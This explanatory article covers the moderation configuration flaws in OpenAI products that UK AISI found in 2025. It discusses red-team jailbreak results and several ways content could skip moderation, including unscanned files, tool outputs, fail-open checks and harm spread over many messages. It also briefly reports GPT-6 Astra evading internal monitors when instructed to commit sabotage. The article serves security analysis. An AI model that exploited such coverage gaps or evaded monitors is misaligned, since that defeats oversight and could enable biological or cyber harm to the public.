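# Configuration flaws that let content bypass moderation in OpenAI products, found by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025

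## What was reported, and what was left out

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, had found a set of flaws in the configuration of OpenAI's products. The flaws, which OpenAI called configuration vulnerabilities, could let malicious content enter or leave a product without triggering moderation, the automated checks outside the main AI model that flag or block prohibited content. UK AISI was examining OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, such as the use of its models to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI said it had changed its product configuration to fix the flaws.

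The public account of the flaws is about one sentence long. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*, posted on 12 September 2025, describes weaknesses through which "malicious content could be inputted or exfiltrated without triggering moderation". OpenAI wrote of "a set", so UK AISI found more than one flaw. Content could pass in either direction. "Exfiltrate" is a security term for getting material out of a system that should hold it back, and here it presumably covers answers that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI fixed the flaws by changing the configuration, and it separately mentions retraining classifiers to fix other weaknesses. It mentions the flaws directly after praising end-to-end testing, in which testers try the whole product as a user meets it instead of one model or classifier alone, so UK AISI very likely found them that way.

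Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created UK AISI in 2023. A 2026 New York Times report, which also appeared in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put its staff at roughly 100 and its government funding at £360 million. Part of its work is red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat a system's protections to find weaknesses. Its red team mainly looks for universal jailbreaks, single attack methods that work across many prohibited requests. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the team had found one in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The team shares its findings with the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

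### The products, and why OpenAI rated them "High"

OpenAI's post names two products whose safeguards UK AISI tested. ChatGPT Agent, released on 17 July 2025, carries out tasks for a user by operating a web browser, running code in a terminal with limited network access, and reading from connected services such as Google Drive. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, is a group of models behind a router that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length before answering. UK AISI began testing in May and continued through both releases.

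OpenAI grades its models under an internal policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the product's safety document, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this. It rated the model "High" as a precaution, because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and ChatGPT Agent did somewhat better.

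The test results behind that decision were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that depend on a thorough search of the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On tasks where searching helped little, SecureBio found that the agent performed about as well as o3. Seven outside experts tried a version that did not refuse requests. They judged that it could significantly help people with some laboratory experience, but that it still made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

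For GPT-5, the rating applied to gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the same precautionary grounds. OpenAI has since extended the practice to its faster models, and *GPT-5.5 Instant* was the first in the "Instant" line that it treated as High in biology.

Once OpenAI treats a model as High, it must have safeguards that reduce the risk enough to justify a release, and it concluded that its safeguards for both products did so. The case for releasing the models therefore depends on these safeguards, so a way to bypass them weakens the case even if the models themselves have not changed.

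### Layers of protection and ways they fail

OpenAI's safeguard stack has three layers. The first is the model's training, which teaches it to refuse any request for help with weaponisation and to withhold detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, those with both peaceful and harmful applications. The second is moderation, in which a fast classifier picks out biology-related content and a slower reasoning model determines whether the user may see it. The third is account enforcement, in which automated systems and human reviewers look for users who seek help with a biological threat. OpenAI bans these users or, in extreme cases, may notify the police.

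OpenAI does not expect refusals alone to be enough. It collected difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety and measured how often each model's own answer stayed safe. It reported 87.9% for ChatGPT Agent and later 92.1% for gpt-5-thinking. The other layers of protection are meant to deal with the remaining unsafe answers.

Such a stack can fail in quite different ways. People often call all of them "jailbreaks" or "bypasses", but it helps to distinguish them.

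In one kind of failure, an attacker gets the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. UK AISI did this to gpt-5-thinking several times without reducing the model's capability, but the monitor, a separate layer of defense, flagged the output. OpenAI saw the same pattern in a public contest on the Gray Swan platform, where participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 of them; the other two were grading errors.

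A monitor can also receive harmful content and misjudge it. On a deliberately hard test set, OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the content it should have caught. The set included attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so the figure does not represent performance on ordinary traffic. UK AISI also found one jailbreak of gpt-5-thinking that got past every layer, which OpenAI was still patching when it published the system card. The company did not explain how the attack got past the monitor, but the monitor most likely misjudged the content. OpenAI said that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

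The configuration flaws belong to neither group. With these flaws, moderation never triggers because of how OpenAI has set up or connected the product. The model may or may not refuse. If the product does not send content to the monitor, or does not act on the verdict, the monitor's accuracy makes no difference. Training the classifier better would not fix the flaw; somebody has to change the product. Published detection rates do not measure these flaws, since OpenAI calculates them on content that the monitor does receive.

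"Without triggering moderation" could also mean that a check ran but flagged nothing because someone had set its threshold, which is also a configuration setting, too high. OpenAI used the word "configuration" for both the flaws and the repair, which rules out a simple misclassification but doesn't show which setting or connection was at fault.

When moderation fails to trigger, account enforcement may also be weaker. OpenAI argues that attackers will lose their accounts, but this depends on their content being flagged, and moderation doesn't flag content it misses. OpenAI says it also scans conversations for signs of misuse, but it is unknown whether those scans would have caught content that bypassed moderation through these flaws.

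### Who reported what

Everything specific about the flaws comes from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) own account is *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a post of a few paragraphs dated 13 September 2025. The post confirmed that UK AISI works with OpenAI and with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to find and fix vulnerabilities, and that both companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It described no individual flaw and referred readers to the two companies' websites for details.

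OpenAI reported UK AISI's overall view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the collaboration. UK AISI's own post contains no such assessment of OpenAI's products.

Later accounts added nothing to the public record. On 25 September, the American standards agency NIST published *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), about the role of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), UK AISI's American counterpart. It too referred readers to the companies. The trade press concentrated on other findings. Derek B. Johnson's CyberScoop article, *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, covered the work on biological misuse but not the configuration flaws.

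UK AISI discussed safeguards again in its trends report, for which the government issued the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* on 18 December 2025. The closest it came to the September finding was a general warning that interfaces "without certain safeguard components" may bring additional vulnerabilities. UK AISI did not link the warning to any company or incident. It had listed eight more posts on its red-team blog by 28 September 2026, but none of their titles suggests a follow-up.

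So the only account of the flaws comes from the company whose products had them. That is a reason for caution about how OpenAI framed the episode, but less so about whether the flaws existed. A company gains little by inventing a flaw in its own moderation, and UK AISI, which knew what it had found, directed readers to OpenAI's account the next day. This gives the finding some support but doesn't confirm each detail.

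### What neither post discloses

OpenAI gave much more detail about another discovery in the same post. CAISI had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. By combining them, an attacker could remotely control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI named the product, gave the number of vulnerabilities, put the success rate of the full attack at about 50% and said that it had fixed the problem within one business day. It published no comparable details about the configuration flaws. Withholding exactly how content could bypass moderation is easy to justify, since a description might help someone find a similar gap, and OpenAI says that it keeps information useful to attackers out of its system cards. But the number of flaws and a repair date seem unlikely to help an attacker.

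Neither OpenAI's post nor UK AISI's gives the following facts:

- The number of configuration flaws. OpenAI counts more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the whole collaboration, but these cover weaknesses of every kind, and it does not break the figure down.
- The products and routes affected. OpenAI wrote that the testing included the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which leaves room for others, and it did not link the flaws to either. Nor did it say whether the content travelled as typed text, in files, through tools or in some other way.
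- Whether the flaws existed in released products or only in prototypes. UK AISI worked with both prototypes and finished products, and on some set-ups that OpenAI had built for the tests. The phrase "our product configuration" suggests something close to what customers used, without establishing it. The question bears on a claim in the July system card, where OpenAI wrote that its system-level protections covered 100% of ChatGPT Agent's production traffic. Flaws confined to a prototype would leave that claim untouched. Flaws in the released agent would mean that the coverage had gaps in practice.
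- How long the flaws lasted. OpenAI gave no date for their introduction, discovery or repair. The testing ran from May and the post appeared in September, so UK AISI presumably found them within those months, but they could be older than the tests.
- Whether anyone exploited them. OpenAI reported no misuse, and it did not report having searched for any. It did write that UK AISI's special access had exposed "certain failures" that ordinary attackers would find much harder to reach, without saying whether the configuration flaws were among them. A lack of moderation flags would be poor evidence either way, because content that passed through these gaps would not have raised any. OpenAI would have had to search stored conversations or other records, and it has not said whether it did.

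## How content can pass without triggering moderation

OpenAI has not said where its moderation failed to trigger, but it has published an outline of how the moderation works that is detailed enough to show where a gap could arise.

### One turn of a conversation

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT Agent to find recent papers on a respiratory virus and summarise their laboratory methods. In the design OpenAI published in July 2025, the user's message goes first to the fast topical classifier, which determines only whether content concerns biology. This message does, so the system escalates it to the slower reasoning monitor. The system would not escalate a question about train times.

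The agent then searches the web, opens papers and perhaps runs code. The system scans the agent's calls to external tools along the way, and the final answer once the agent has finished.

The reasoning monitor sorts the answer using a taxonomy of biological threats, and the category determines whether the user may see it. The most serious category is weaponisation, which covers help that hardly anyone could need for a legitimate purpose. High-risk dual-use content is help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, growth or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent, even if the user wants to make a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use content covers general explanations that would not be enough on their own for someone to do the laboratory work. A broad summary of the papers would probably pass, while a detailed protocol for modifying the virus would not.

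### Recall and precision

OpenAI published two main figures for each check. Recall is the share of the content a check ought to flag that it does flag. Precision is the share of flagged content that deserved the flag. The figures from July 2025 describe an early version of the system:

| Check | What it separates | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology from other conversations | 0.960 | 0.737 |
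| Reasoning monitor (hard examples) | Dangerous biology from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

At these rates, the classifier would escalate 960 of every 1,000 biology-related messages and miss 40. It would also escalate about 340 messages that have nothing to do with biology, for a total of about 1,300. Those false alarms do little harm, since the reasoning monitor can clear them. A false alarm from the reasoning monitor matters more because it can block a legitimate answer, and about 35% of what the monitor flagged in the test was content it should have let through. OpenAI tuned both checks for high recall and acknowledged that they would sometimes block safe uses.

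The two rows come from very different tests. For the classifier, OpenAI used a sample resembling ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels presumably produced by another model, so the recall figure partly measures agreement with those labels. For the monitor, biology experts labelled the hard examples by hand. Precision also depends on how common harmful content is. Such content is surely much rarer in ordinary traffic than among the hard examples, so the monitor's precision in live use could be quite different.

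The classifier's recall also depends on its escalation threshold, which OpenAI set to catch at least 95% of biology-related content.

### Why a better classifier does not close a gap

The system blocks a harmful answer only if the classifier escalates it and the monitor then flags it. If the two recalls were independent and comparable, the system would catch about 80% of harmful content (0.960 × 0.838).

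The 80% is useful only as an illustration, because the first figure covers all biology in ordinary traffic, most of it harmless, while the second covers hard cases. The true figure would be lower if an attacker could fool both checks at once by disguising the subject of a message, which might be possible. But the system scans several times in each turn, so a later scan may catch what an earlier one missed.

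If moderation does not run on one route through the product, the system catches nothing sent that way. If 1% of harmful content took that route, the overall catch rate would fall only from 80.4% to 79.6%, which would be easy to overlook. But an attacker who discovers the gap can send everything through it, and none of that content will be caught. Replacing both models with perfect ones would raise the catch rate to 100% on every other route, but it would still be zero on this one.

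Moderation's accuracy is different from its coverage, which is the share of routes on which it runs and can act. An attacker still has to find a gap in coverage, and the model may still refuse the request. OpenAI also expects that causing severe harm would require persistent use of the model over weeks or months. A gap that OpenAI closes within days would then be of limited use, but one that stays open for months could be very useful.

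FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT Agent's safeguards before release and found three vulnerabilities, each of which overcame some but not all layers of defence. According to OpenAI, the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which made monitoring a potential single point of failure. FAR.AI nonetheless concluded that the agent appeared more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

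### Where gaps could arise

The possibilities below are inferences from OpenAI's published designs, not UK AISI's findings. OpenAI itself listed two of them, the early display of text and harm spread over many messages, as remaining risks. There is no public evidence that UK AISI reported any of them.

**Inputs the system may not scan.** ChatGPT Agent takes in typed messages, images, web pages, the results of code and files from connected services. OpenAI said the system scans user messages, external tool calls and the final output. A tool call is normally the request an agent sends to a tool, so it is unclear whether the system also scans what the tool returns. It is also unclear whether the classifier can read text inside an image, or whether a slide deck the agent produces counts as final output. OpenAI said it tested the checks on prompts and generated content, but it gave no separate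 figures for tool calls or files. OpenAI's list may also be incomplete, since it omits the agent's reasoning, which FAR.AI understood the system to monitor.

An unscanned input is less dangerous if the system still scans the answer, but the answer may look harmless on its own. For example, a one-line correction to an experiment reveals little if the monitor has not received the document describing the experiment.

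ChatGPT Agent shows the user a running view of its work, which OpenAI calls the visible trajectory. OpenAI acknowledged that disallowed biological information could "briefly appear outside a final answer", either in this view or in a summary of the model's reasoning, even when the system went on to block the answer. In such cases, the monitor correctly blocks the answer, but too late to keep all of the text from the user. OpenAI considered the risk limited because it doubted that these fragments would be detailed and actionable enough to cause harm, but it published no measurements to support this.

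Three weeks later, OpenAI left this risk out of the corresponding list for GPT-5. It did not say whether it had fixed the problem or no longer considered it worth listing.

Content could pass unchecked if a moderation check does not finish and the product is configured to let unchecked content through rather than hold it back. OpenAI has not described which configuration it uses. It reported "system reliability" above 99.9% for both the classifier and the monitor but did not define the term. If it means the share of checks that finish, up to about one check in 1,000 might not.

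Moderation settings can differ between models and products. For GPT-5, OpenAI claimed full coverage only for gpt-5-thinking, including its "pro" setting, and for gpt-5-thinking-mini. It made no such claim for gpt-5-main, the fast model, or gpt-5-thinking-nano, a smaller model for developers. This is consistent with its policy, since it had not announced a High rating for either model. The product must therefore apply the right checks each time the router switches between models, and a mistake would leave a covered model without its moderation.

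GPT-5 was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and released through its API, the interface that lets developers build the model into their own products. OpenAI may withhold output from a developer's user whom it has flagged until the monitor has cleared that output. In other cases, the monitor may run while the model is still writing and interrupt it. This is faster for the user, but some text may reach them before the interruption.

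Some API customers have an agreement under which OpenAI keeps none of the generated text. OpenAI still screens that text for biological risk, but if the screening failed, OpenAI could not search the text later to find out what it had missed.

A user might spread a harmful project over many messages, collecting harmless-looking pieces in separate sessions and putting them together elsewhere. Every scan could then run properly and find nothing to block. OpenAI judged this risk to be low based on a test in which people with no biology background took hour-long quizzes about producing two biological threats, with and without ChatGPT Agent. On one topic the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and on the other it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, so smaller effects remain possible. An hour-long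 quiz is also weak evidence about a process that OpenAI expects to take weeks or months.

### What "100%" can mean

OpenAI claimed in the July 2025 system card that its "always-on" protections covered 100% of ChatGPT Agent's production traffic. This claim has two possible readings.

The percentage of traffic covered by moderation doesn't show which parts of each conversation were scanned. On the narrow reading, OpenAI had switched moderation on for every conversation with the released agent, which may well have been true. OpenAI could still describe all of its traffic as covered if the system scanned typed messages and ignored every attached file.

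The claim can be accurate only in the narrow sense, which offers less protection against someone looking for a gap. The system could not have checked everything that entered or left the agent and acted on the verdict before the user saw anything, because OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that users might see disallowed text in the visible trajectory before the system blocked the answer. OpenAI did not publish how it arrived at the figure or which routes it counted.

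### The design in 2026

OpenAI has kept and built on the two-tier structure. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity, with a topical classifier that runs before a "safety reasoner" that blocks high-risk answers. The version of GPT-5.5 supplied to UK AISI also had a configuration issue, which prevented the institute from verifying the final cyber safeguards.

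OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the July design, which goes further. GPT-5.6 consists of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of capability. All three have the two-tier system for both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it scans messages in all conversations, but in the card's introduction it referred to scanning "certain conversations". The most likely explanation is that every conversation goes through the first tier and only flagged ones reach the second. "Messages" is vaguer than the 2025 list, and OpenAI did not specify whether the term includes tool calls and files.

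Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which monitor patterns in the model's internal computations while it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the stream of text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. This addresses the problem of text appearing before moderation has finished checking it, although the system cannot take back words the user saw before the pause. OpenAI uses these classifiers only for "higher risk use cases", a term it does not define, and Luna does not have them.

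OpenAI now reports recall for the whole two-tier system instead of for each tier:

| Area | Prompts | Generated answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

These figures come from a new set of difficult examples, so they can't be meaningfully compared with the 80% worked out above, but they help show how much a partial gap might reduce recall. The overall figure is higher than the other two, so it can't be their average. It presumably counts a case as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. If so, losing the prompt scan in biology would lower recall from 94.8% to 89.7%, and losing both scans would lower it to zero.

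Treating the checks in the table as independent would overstate how many cases the system catches. If its misses on prompts were unrelated to its misses on answers, it would catch almost 99% of the biology cases and about 95% of the cybersecurity cases. The reported figures are well below that, especially in cybersecurity, so when one scan misses a case, the other is more likely than average to miss it too.

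OpenAI describes one monitor design for GPT-5.6 and no separate version for the API. The differences it reports concern what happens after the monitor flags something. Thresholds and practices for account enforcement vary between products, and OpenAI may move a suspicious account to "a more restrictive blocking configuration". API customers can attach an identifier to each of their users so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole service. Approved researchers get a more permissive configuration, though OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous help. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, can also retry a prompt on a less capable model. These options all have legitimate purposes, but OpenAI has to configure each one correctly.

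GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safeguards build on those of GPT-5.6. OpenAI can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and it has given its monitors more context to help them catch cyber abuse by those users. That should help against harm spread over many messages.

OpenAI also added a monitor that follows Astra's reasoning and actions in real time whenever the released model uses tools. It is meant to stop the model from taking seriously harmful actions that nobody authorised, so it does not replace moderation of user requests. Like moderation, it can make mistakes even when it covers everything. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists more recent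 cards than Astra's, for GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.1 Terra.

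## How the flaws were found and fixed

UK AISI began testing in May 2025, before OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, so the early rounds used the older model o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards. OpenAI supplied specific questions about biological risks, and the testers looked for ways to get prohibited answers past the model and its monitors. They reported what they found, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met roughly once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

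### What the testers could see and switch off

An outside attacker sees only whether ChatGPT answers, and often has to guess which layer of safeguards blocked a response. UK AISI could examine the layers separately. OpenAI listed the kinds of access it had provided but said little about what each was for. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, explains how government testers used similar access to Anthropic's systems.

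OpenAI gave UK AISI "helpful-only" models, from which it had removed certain guardrails so that they would answer requests the normal model refuses. With such a model, a tester can check whether moderation blocks a prohibited answer without first having to persuade the model to give one. At Anthropic, testers developed attacks on unprotected models and then refined them against increasingly strong defences. They also used helpful-only models to score harmful answers precisely, which matters because some attacks get past the safeguards but leave the model's answers too muddled to be useful.

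During testing, OpenAI also switched off selected protections, including account bans, so that UK AISI could probe one part of the system at a time. Bans might have ended the work quickly. In a separate exercise, OpenAI sent two days of traffic from other red-teamers through its enforcement process, and its staff banned everyone who had been active.

UK AISI could see from the internal policy text which answers OpenAI allowed. Without that text, a tester who receives a detailed answer about a virus can't be sure whether the safeguards failed or OpenAI allows that answer.

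The testers could also read the monitors' chain of thought, the reasoning a monitor writes before it gives a verdict. This can show that a monitor understood a text but put it in too mild a category. It could presumably also help expose a configuration flaw. If a monitor wrote nothing about a message, it never examined it, either because the topical classifier did not escalate the message or because the product did not send it for checking. OpenAI has not said whether UK AISI found the flaws this way.

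Testing prototypes of the safeguards let UK AISI find weaknesses before customers relied on the safeguards. But a prototype's settings and connections may differ from those of the finished product, so testing the prototype can't establish how the product behaves.

### Why end-to-end testing can find more

OpenAI's own tests fed content directly to its classifier and monitor. They did not cover the other software that, in a live product, has to collect the content, send it to the classifier, wait for the result and act on it.

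A hypothetical product might accept typed messages and attached files but send only the messages to moderation. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal this gap. A tester using the whole product could put the same text in a message and in a file, and see moderation trigger only for the message. Since the text is the same, the fault must lie in how the product handles files.

GPT-5 used the same classifier and monitor as ChatGPT Agent, so OpenAI reprinted the earlier test results instead of running new tests. That is reasonable for judging accuracy, but a classifier that works in one product still has to be connected correctly to the next.

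OpenAI had people attack GPT-5 with a prototype of the monitoring system switched on. In one campaign, 19 red-teamers with doctorates in biology reported 46 potential jailbreaks of gpt-5-thinking through the API. OpenAI judged that three contained information specific enough to be practically useful for developing bioweapons, and wrote that the monitor "would have" blocked them. The wording suggests that OpenAI ran the monitor on the saved answers afterwards. If so, the check tested whether the monitor could recognise dangerous answers, but not whether a live product would have sent those answers to the monitor.

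End-to-end testing can only find gaps on the routes testers try, and when harmful content gets through, testers cannot tell from the answer alone which part failed. UK AISI could both test the whole product and see its inner workings, which is probably why this part of the collaboration was so productive.

### What UK AISI and other testers found

By the time OpenAI published the ChatGPT Agent system card in July, UK AISI had identified seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. All seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI wrote that it had patched them all and would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing, so the institute had apparently not yet tested that version.

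The seven attacks probably feature in some of the more than a dozen vulnerability reports that OpenAI counted in September, and one report could cover several weaknesses, so it would be wrong to add the two figures together. It is also unknown whether any of the seven used a configuration flaw. In *Our 2025 year in review*, UK AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that the institute's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", but he did not give a figure for each company. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a UK AISI team leader mentioned only "a number of attacks".

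Other groups tested the same products with less inside access or for less time:

| Testers | Target | Result reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | o3, then early ChatGPT Agent | 7 universal attacks over four rounds |
| 16 biosafety experts | Pre-release ChatGPT Agent | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT Agent | 3 partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours |
| UK AISI | gpt-5-thinking | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which evaded every layer |
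| 19 biology experts | gpt-5-thinking through the API | 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours, 3 with practically useful detail |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 through the API | Several partial vulnerabilities and one potential full bypass in 80 hours |

The 16 biosafety experts used the web interface, with early versions of moderation active, and tried to score as highly as possible on a list of dangerous content. Of their 179 submissions, they considered 110 unsafe and 69 safe but worth a second look. They thought the model had been too cautious in 25 of those 69. OpenAI dealt with the 16 submissions above its threshold by changing moderation or the product, or by deciding on review that its policy allowed the content. It did not say how many it resolved each way, so the number of real failures could be well below 16.

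Some of those fixes may have been changes to the product, so these experts could also have found faults outside the classifiers. But OpenAI credits only UK AISI with finding the configuration flaws. The experts' task was to obtain dangerous content, and there is no indication that they could see which checks had run.

FAR.AI and OpenAI give different impressions of how well the safeguards worked in the GPT-5 test. According to OpenAI, the potential full bypass made the answers much worse, and FAR.AI found no attack that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality output. FAR.AI's newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reported that its testers "managed to fully bypass all real-time safeguards", a vulnerability OpenAI mitigated before release. The newsletter does not mention any loss of quality. Both accounts can be true, particularly since account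 bans are not a real-time safeguard.

### Which repairs fit which faults

OpenAI wrote that UK AISI's reports led it to make engineering fixes in its products, fix how it implemented policy enforcement, and train its classifiers further. It also described the configuration changes. It did not say which repair addressed which kind of fault, but its descriptions make it possible to match them roughly.

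Training is a suitable fix when a classifier receives harmful content but misjudges it. UK AISI found a set of universal jailbreaks, some by hand and some with automated attacks. OpenAI used this set both to improve its monitors and to measure them. Saved attacks stay useful after the first repair because OpenAI can rerun them on every new version.

A fault in policy enforcement presumably means that the rule is sound but the software doesn't apply it properly. For example, the product might show an answer that the monitor has flagged, or the system might fail to pass a flagged account to a reviewer. OpenAI gave no example of its own. Product engineering is a broader category and could include building a new check.

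Changing the configuration means altering the settings or connections of existing parts. OpenAI made "a range of improvements" of this kind, so correcting one setting was evidently not enough. These fixes should be easier to test than a retrained classifier, which catches only a certain percentage of attacks, because moderation should run every time on a repaired route. But a later product update could break the connection again, even if the classifier is unchanged.

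OpenAI has a procedure called rapid remediation for weaknesses that emerge after a launch. Staff may reproduce the attack, confirm that the safeguards missed it, patch the automated systems, update the policy and safety tests, and decide whether a model needs retraining. They should find a configuration flaw when they work out why the safeguards missed the attack. Retraining the model without doing this would leave the flaw in place. OpenAI did not say whether it used this procedure for UK AISI's findings.

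### Flaws of other kinds at OpenAI and Anthropic

The two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent would have let an outside attacker take over a user's session, making the user the victim. With the configuration flaws, the user would normally be misusing the product, and the possible victims would be members of the public.

CAISI's attack was also hard to build. The team at first thought other security measures made the software vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It got past these measures by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that an AI agent then follows. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the vulnerabilities.

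UK AISI and CAISI tested Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and preventing jailbreaks. Anthropic described several weaknesses that let testers disguise harmful content so that the classifiers did not recognise it. These were mainly failures of accuracy, since the content reached the classifiers. Anthropic patched some and improved its detection to deal with others.

One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching only that attack, because it wanted to remove the underlying class of weakness. The type of fault therefore does not always determine the repair, since a company can respond to a detection failure by redesigning the system around the classifier.

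### Whether real attackers could have done the same

Many of the weaknesses would probably have been harder for an outsider to find because, as OpenAI points out, real attackers lack UK AISI's access and risk losing their accounts.

It is a weaker argument that the flaws would have been hard to use, because exploiting a configuration flaw may take very little skill once somebody knows about it, perhaps no more than sending content by one route instead of another. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not said what using the flaws involved. They may have depended on conditions an ordinary user could not create.

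Finding a jailbreak also takes longer than using a known one. The AI Security Institute compared two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Knowledge of a configuration flaw could spread in the same way.

### UK AISI's verdict

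According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the collaboration, developing a universal attack that evaded all moderation required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags.

UK AISI's trends report broadly supports the verdict. It describes significant progress in safeguards against biological misuse at some companies, and much less for other systems and other kinds of misuse. But the evidence OpenAI gives for the verdict concerns attacks on active moderation. Someone looking for a gap in moderation coverage might trigger flags during the search, then none once they found the gap and used it.

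*ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, had raised a related objection a week after the product's release. OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities that testers found, but it was unclear how hard it would be to find more. The author also doubted that bans would work, because users can open several accounts. OpenAI says it has measures to stop banned users from returning under new accounts, but it has not published how well they work.

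UK AISI tested repeatedly and found universal attacks harder to develop after OpenAI's fixes, which partly answers the first objection. OpenAI reported no comparable result for configuration flaws and did not say whether UK AISI had looked for more of them after the fixes.

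## Whether outsiders can check the fixes

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed that its 2025 configuration changes work. UK AISI had privileged access and OpenAI's cooperation when it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but it still met a practical obstacle to checking this kind of fix.

### The GPT-5.5 test

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity as well as biology, and UK AISI tested its cyber safeguards before release. In six hours of expert work, the testers developed a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had given them, including in longer agentic sessions. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it supplied to UK AISI had a configuration issue, so UK AISI could not verify how well the final set-up worked.

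This problem differed from the 2025 flaws because the fault was in the version supplied for testing. OpenAI didn't explain what had gone wrong or report that anything had bypassed moderation in the released product.

A test result holds only for the configuration tested, because the same model can run with different thresholds, classifiers and connections, and an attack that works against one configuration may fail against another. UK AISI broke an earlier version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, but that result does not establish whether the same attack, or a modified one, would have worked against the version customers received.

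OpenAI also had evidence about that version from separate campaigns, in which outside red-teamers attacked the cyber safeguards with prompts chosen to test the limits of the policy, including in longer agentic tasks. OpenAI reported that its final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from these campaigns, and it made a similar claim for biology.

Unlike UK AISI's evidence, this evidence concerns the final configuration. But it covers only attacks that the red-teamers had already found and that had been verified and rated as severe. OpenAI did not disclose the number of attacks, the names of the testers, or whether it had also tried UK AISI's jailbreak on the final configuration. Blocking a known attack is also easier than withstanding an expert who can adapt it to the new defences.

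Tests of the model's abilities had a similar limitation. SecureBio examined two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off. These versions differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations. It had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get past the safeguards.

### Later tests

UK AISI does not appear to have published a completed retest of GPT-5.5's final safeguards. No title listed on its blog since April mentions one, and neither did OpenAI when it described UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6's safeguards. UK AISI may have done a retest without publishing it.

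In the GPT-5.6 tests, UK AISI had much the same inside access as in 2025 and saw the classifiers' labels in real time. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

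OpenAI also published a before-and-after result for one of its repairs. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks and ran the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak. The initial safeguards reduced this to 10.0%, and after further changes the attack no longer succeeded. OpenAI has published no comparable result for the 2025 configuration flaws. A useful one would show how often moderation ran on each affected route before and after the change.

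Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards, using a custom connection that OpenAI said mirrored the product's behaviour. That is a sensible way to test whether a classifier can be fooled, but the custom connection might lack a configuration flaw that the product has, or have one of its own.

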